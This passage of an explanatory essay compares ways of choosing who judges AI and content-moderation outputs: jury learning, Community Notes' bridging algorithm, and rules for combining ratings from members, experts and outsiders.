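Dropping contested criteria doesn't work when the whole question is contested, as it often is with offensive comments. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) requires developers to choose whose opinions should count. Its system learned from 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. It can predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment.

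A developer specifies what kinds of people should fill 12 jury seats, for example six women and six men of various ethnicities. The system draws matching people from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same make-up and reports the median. The make-up can change with the subject, so that comments about women go to a jury with more women. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict.

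Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries for the study. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's usual mix of raters, and reached a different verdict from a standard classifier on about 14% of comments. These tended to be comments that people disagreed about more. Some of the changes may come from the new prediction method rather than from who sat on the jury. A comparison with simulated juries that had the dataset's original mix would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the jury's makeup.

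The predictions rely more on individuals than on groups. On a scale from 0 to 4, the standard classifier missed people's ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding their demographic groups reduced the average error to 0.81, and adding who each person was reduced it further to 0.61. Orlikowski and colleagues point out that the study didn't test individual identity without the groups, so the groups may add nothing once the system includes individual identity. A jury seat for a Black woman is therefore filled by a prediction about one particular Black woman, and drawing 100 juries keeps her predicted rating from standing in for those of all Black women.

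*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that predicts judgements at least as well as jury learning and trains about twice as fast. But better predictions don't represent people who are missing from the data. If a dataset doesn't record whether annotators are autistic, developers can't use it to simulate an autistic juror, yet recording this could expose private information if the dataset leaked. Simulated jurors also can't persuade one another or complain that the developer asked the wrong question.

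### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A jury's verdict still depends on how many seats each side gets. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, tries to avoid this by looking for agreement across sides. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Researchers call this approach bridging, and *Bridging Systems* (2023) proposes using it for content recommendation and governance too.

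The system finds the sides by fitting a model to the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint. The last two terms, fᵤ and fₙ, are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line, where people who rate alike end up close together. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, the predicted rating goes up. Whether a note is published depends mainly on iₙ.

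Suppose 900 members sit at +1 and 100 neighbours at −1, and ignore the baseline and differences in generosity. If all the members call a note helpful and all the neighbours call it unhelpful, its average rating is 0.9. The model fits this split with iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If 70% of each side call a second note helpful, its average rating and its iₙ are both 0.7. Bridging therefore favours the second note, although a vote would favour the first, because in this simple case the 100 neighbours together count for as much as the 900 members.

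The published notes seem to be good. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate. The team works on Community Notes, so it isn't an independent judge of the system, but other people did the study.

Bridging also lets people judge notes written by AI. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), a language model wrote 1,614 notes for X. Raters on the left, centre and right all found its notes helpful more often than notes by humans. X still published a smaller share of them (13%, against 18% of human notes), probably because the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and later notes attract fewer ratings. By June 2026, another AI writer, built by Miller and colleagues, supplied 52% of all published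 notes. It predicts which notes raters will like and deletes its own unpromising ones after as few as three ratings. People still choose which notes to publish, but AI increasingly influences which notes they can choose from.

### What bridging suppresses

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes and found that X had published only 10.85% of the notes. The rate was 27% for notes about scams but under 7% for notes about immigration or about Israel and Gaza. Notes on divisive subjects may be worse on average, but *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) warns that the bridging rule can also suppress corrections of politically sensitive claims when the facts are clear. Bridging comes close to letting one camp veto a true statement that it strongly dislikes.

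The rule also covers only the disagreement that the model can represent. X's model has one line, which corresponds roughly to left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that caused little division on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Andreou and Sirivianos don't claim that X should have published the rest, some of which may be less helpful. Requiring agreement on both lines would be stricter than the current rule.

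The choice of dividing line between raters may matter even more for outputs tailored to a group. Requiring agreement between left and right doesn't protect autistic people if their disagreements with other raters have little to do with politics. A developer could instead require agreement between members and neighbours, but would then have to decide which groups count as sides.

Rules about who may judge can also change the judgements. In September 2022, X began to tie volunteers' right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the eventual outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. Controversial subjects also received a smaller share of new notes. X changed its standard for helpfulness at about the same time, so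 the new rule may not explain all of these changes. But raters who had joined before the rule shifted more than newcomers did, which suggests that some were adapting to it. A developer that dropped member raters for disagreeing with its experts could similarly lead the remaining members to hide their disagreement.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent given their viewpoint, even if they usually disagree with the majority. In their tests, this weighting predicted the following week's ratings better than X's method did.

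*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that many published notes later disappear because like-minded raters rally to them while opponents turn against them. Andreou and Sirivianos also report that a small minority of raters cast most of the ratings, which may give a few very active people a large influence.

### Two histories, several winners

A developer can also let members rate how well an output serves them, while experts or outside evaluators set a minimum safety standard that the output must meet first. If the developer averaged everyone's ratings instead, high ratings from members could make up for a low safety rating.

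Suppose a chatbot writes two new histories of the border dispute. Neither invents a massacre, but the first leaves out the expulsion of some of the neighbours' families. A panel of 80 group members, 10 historians and 10 neighbours rates each history from 1 to 5.

| | First history | Second history | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Average ratings* | | | |
| Members | 4.6 | 4.1 | |
| Historians | 3.2 | 4.4 | |
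| Neighbours | 2.0 | 3.5 | |
| *Rules* | | | |
| Pooled average of all 100 people | 4.20 | 4.07 | First |
| Average of the three groups' scores | 3.27 | 4.00 | Second |
| Members alone | 4.6 | 4.1 | First |
| Members, if historians give at least 3 | 4.6 | 4.1 | First |
| Members, if historians give at least 3.5 | Fails | 4.1 | Second |
| Lowest group score | 2.0 | 3.5 | Second |

The pooled average depends on whom the developer happened to recruit. If the panel has equal numbers of historians and neighbours, the first history wins whenever members make up more than 73% of the panel. This is hard to defend, because the mix of judges has nothing to do with the quality of the history.

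Whether an output passes a floor depends on how high the floor is and who sets it. If psychiatrist C in Jafari and colleagues' study set a floor of 3 for boundaries, at least 92% of the chatbot replies would fail, whereas psychiatrist A would pass most of them. Floors should work better for specific faults, such as a missing warning for someone on warfarin, because two experts are more likely to agree on whether the warning is there.

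Using the lowest group score protects the neighbours best, but it gives ten people a great deal of power. If individual ratings typically vary by a point, the average of ten could easily be off by 0.3. Using the lowest score also depends on every group using the scale the same way. Neighbours who habitually rate everything a point lower would nearly always decide the result. X's model handles this better because it adjusts for how generous each rater is.

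This rule can still choose an answer that both sides like. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people in the United States rated AI answers on 20 political issues. On every issue, at least one answer had average approval above 0.6 from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. People in a violent border dispute might be harder to satisfy.

### The cost to small communities

Dividing the judgement takes more people than asking one panel. Johnson and colleagues held workshops with 27 people to cover six objects, paying participants £75 in the UK and 500 rupees (about £5) in India. They acknowledge that developers couldn't do the same for thousands of communities.

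They suggest that members could instead correct a rubric drafted by a model. GPT-4o's draft for the saree was close to the members' version, but its draft for the braille notetaker required a visual display, which a blind person cannot use. Members may also overlook what a draft leaves out. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, people took some of their criteria from the answers they had just read.

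Bridging needs even more people, because each side has to supply raters. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.76% of the Greek notes. Andreou and Sirivianos calculate that this rate would have been 11.68%, slightly above the overall average, if Greek notes had received as many ratings as others. AI could write more notes in Greek, but people who read Greek would still have to rate them.

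In a small community, the same few people may have to write the criteria, rate the outputs and answer objections. A developer could reduce their work by first asking members, experts and outsiders to judge the same small sample. If the three groups mostly agree on a kind of output, whoever is easiest to recruit could judge the rest of that kind. Members could then spend their time on the kinds of output the groups disagree about.

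### Who assigns the judges

Each of these designs still leaves someone in charge, so the dispute shifts to who should assign the judges. Researchers decided which criteria were too contested for a rubric, moderators filled the jury seats, and X chose a model with one line. Someone must also set the minimum safety standard and decide what happens when judges disagree.

How a question is classified can matter as much as how it is answered, because the classification determines who judges it. Autistic workers should judge advice to skip after-work drinks if it is a matter of taste, but a job coach has a claim to decide if following it could hurt their careers. An expert who wants more control can label a preference as a safety issue, and a developer who wants less scrutiny can treat a safety issue as a matter of taste.

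This is a serious objection, but returning to a single judge doesn't answer it. Somebody also has to decide that only members count and who qualifies as a member, though that decision is harder to notice because it doesn't look like a choice.

Defenders of divided judgement reply that people can at least contest an assignment that is public. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the make-up of their simulated juries and let anyone try alternatives. They compare this to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American court case objects that the other side removed jurors for an impermissible reason, such as race. They also warn that a company could use its jury to avoid blame, and insist that the company remains responsible for the verdicts.

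A developer should publish the questions, the judges, the weights and the method for settling conflicts before it collects any ratings. In the example of the two histories, three of the six rules favour each history, so a developer that already had the ratings could choose either one and publish a reasonable-sounding rule to justify it.

Community Notes shows that openness helps. X publishes its code and ratings, which is how outside researchers found the second line of disagreement and the drift towards the majority. But X keeps only the latest ratings online, and the June 2026 file became unavailable before Andreou and Sirivianos had finished their tests on it. Only X can change the model, and they found that it still used a single line of disagreement, although X has said that it expects to add more as its data grow.
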